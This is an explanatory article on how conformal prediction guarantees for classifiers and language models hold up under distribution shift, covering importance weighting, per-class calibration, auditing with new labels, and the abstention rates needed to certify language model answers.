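Suppose emergencies make up 1% of the calibration set but 10% of real use, and the chatbot can tell emergencies from routine questions. Each emergency then has a weight of 10 and each routine case a weight of 0.91. With ten emergencies among 999 cases and a target of 1%, the chatbot may answer a new routine question at a threshold that produced up to ten routine failures and no emergency failures in calibration. For a new emergency, the threshold must have produced no failures at all. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a common formula, these 999 cases are equivalent to about 550 equally weighted ones.

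Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements. They aimed for 90% coverage and artificially changed the mix of test cases.

| Method | Coverage after the shift |
|---|---|
| No weights | 82.2% |
| True weights | 90.8% |
| Estimated weights | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, which works well with five measurements per case but is much harder with free text. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the guarantee requires the weights to be exactly or nearly right. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate them for raw prompts.

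Lin and colleagues instead convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the ratio from those. They tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice exam questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs of subjects. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of its 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The weighted version raised every model's median coverage but made the lists of answers somewhat longer. Its proven coverage, however, is 90% minus a term that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires labels from the new subject.

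### Two worlds with the same messages

Weighting also assumes that the right answer to a given message has not changed, and unlabelled messages are not enough to confirm this. In the earlier example, 2% of a chatbot's users had an infection, and a user with a cough and fever had a 7.5% chance of having it. If 40% of infected users and 10% of the others report these symptoms, 10.6% of all users do. One month, that share rises to 16%.

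In one scenario, an outbreak has raised the infection rate to 20%, and half of the users with these symptoms are now infected. In the other, the developer has advertised to people with coughs and fevers, and still only 7.5% of users with these symptoms are infected. The new messages and the old labelled cases are the same in both scenarios, so any method that uses only these data must give the same advice in both. If that advice is cautious enough for the outbreak, it will send many people to a doctor needlessly in the other scenario.

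A few labels would help the developer tell the two worlds apart, but more unlabelled messages would not. Testing 100 users with these symptoms would find about 50 infected in the first world and about eight in the second.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. If the shift can take any form, a method that uses no new labels and is reliable for every class in both worlds must give longer lists than necessary in one of them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a similar limit for accuracy estimates, showing that every method relies on some assumption about the shift and none works for all shifts. Neither result rules out a guarantee when someone knows what kind of shift has occurred.

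A limit on the size of the shift would also help. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected failure rate can rise by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event between the old and new conditions. If that distance is 2%, a guaranteed rate of 1% becomes at most 3%. If the worst error has a loss of 24, the same distance could add 0.48 to an expected loss meant to stay below 0.01. The distance depends on the right answers as well as the messages, so a developer cannot measure it from messages alone.

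### Groups hidden by the average

Even without a shift, a guarantee can hold on average while one group fares badly, just as a system can be 99% accurate and never report an emergency.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately, which works as long as cases within a class remain exchangeable. Han and colleagues tried it on image and video classifiers after several shifts, with a target of 90%. The table compares one shared threshold with one per class, using labels only from the old setting.

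| Shift | Average coverage, shared | Worst class, shared | Worst class, separate | Labels per list, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

In the first row, the average is well above the target even though the lists usually miss one class. Separate thresholds largely fix this problem, but they have no effect in the last row. Nobody could have predicted from the old thresholds alone whether separate ones would help.

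Labels from the new setting solve this, but rare classes make them expensive. For a guarantee that covers every class at once, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs m labelled cases per class, where:

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K)

Here α is the acceptable miss rate, K is the number of classes, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails for at least one class. With two classes (emergency and routine), a miss rate of 1% and 95% confidence, a hospital needs 437 labelled cases of each class. If 1% of patients have an emergency, it would have to label nearly 44,000 randomly chosen patients to find 437 emergencies. With fewer labelled emergencies, the procedure keeps its guarantee only by listing "emergency" as a possibility for every patient.

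### Auditing an old model with new labels

A smaller set of new labels can still show where an old model has become unreliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the new labels to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old one will be right. It uses these predictions to adjust the old model's probabilities, then calibrates on the remaining labels. The method assumes that future cases resemble the new labelled ones, but it makes no assumption about what changed.

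One test used a model that detects tumours in tissue images from one hospital. A tenth of the new images came from another hospital. An image counts as "hard" below if the old model was right on at most a third of similar images.

| Method | Coverage, all images | Coverage, hard images | Labels per list, all | Labels per list, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90.1% | 19.7% | 1.04 | 1.10 |
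| Audited model | 90.1% | 78.8% | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Retrained model | 90.1% | 88.8% | 1.25 | 1.36 |

All three methods met the 90% target, although the old model's lists missed the right answer on four out of five hard images. The audit fixed most of these misses while barely lengthening the average list. Retraining did even better on the hard images, but more often listed both "tumour" and "no tumour" for easy ones, which would leave doctors with more images to review. A hospital that cares most about missed tumours might still prefer retraining.

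Higher coverage can also come from lists so long that they barely narrow down the answer. In a test on everyday photographs with 2,000 new labels, auditing raised coverage of the hard images from 45.8% to 88.8%, but the average list for them contained 8.3 of the ten possible labels. Such a list is a useful warning to a person who can look at the image, but it gives an automated system almost no basis for acting. This version of the method also guarantees only 90% coverage overall, while another version extends the guarantee to groups defined by the audit model's predictions.

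### How often a language model must abstain

A language model can't easily list every possible answer, so developers usually let it abstain when its confidence is low. They must then specify whether the target error rate applies to all questions or only to those the model answers. A model that answers 2% of questions and gets half of them wrong has an error rate of 1% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

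For the second definition, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum rate of abstention. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and abstains on a share a. At most α of its answers may be wrong, and at best every question it skips is one it would have got wrong:

μ ≤ α × (1 − a) + a

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

One model had a 24% error rate when extracting names from news text. To reduce the error rate to 10% among the answers it gives, it must abstain at least 15.6% of the time, even if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Real confidence scores are much worse than that, so the model will have to abstain more often.

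Kotte tried to certify six open models across 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target (5% to 20%). The most successful method certified 80 combinations, mostly on easy tasks, and abstained 11.5% of the time on those. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Across five random splits, one of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target.

The results were much worse when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive method, which changes its threshold after learning whether each answer was right, did no better. By the more lenient definition, which counts errors over all questions, it met the target in five transfers, but only by abstaining on 75% to 100% of questions. The models would have been wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions if they had answered them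 all, so any method that met the target for errors among answers would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of them.

A third method stayed within the target in all 16 transfers, but it needs to be given the right answer to every question, including those it skipped. A hospital may eventually learn most diagnoses, but the developer of a public chatbot rarely learns what happened to its users. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the questions it answers cannot guarantee the target under every possible shift unless it never answers.

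A system can meet an error target by refusing nearly every question. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a procedure that guarantees both that the system will answer at least a stated share of questions in the new setting and that at most a stated share of those answers will be wrong. If the data can't support both guarantees, the procedure issues no certificate. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when given the true density ratio and only eight when it had to estimate the ratio. None of these certificates proved false. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact violated the guarantees by a statistically significant margin in 662 settings. After calibration on questions about Wikipedia articles, Liu and colleagues' procedure issued no certificate for questions about news stories.

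Longer answers are harder to handle because they can mix true and false claims. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), the usual approach splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those that score poorly. A language model then often rewrites the remaining claims into fluent text, and it can add false claims that the calibration didn't cover. The filter may also remove a correct warning, such as advice to seek help if a rash spreads. To address both problems, a developer would have to calibrate on the final text and count harmful omissions as losses. The loss can then rise as the filter becomes more cautious, so the basic rule no longer applies.
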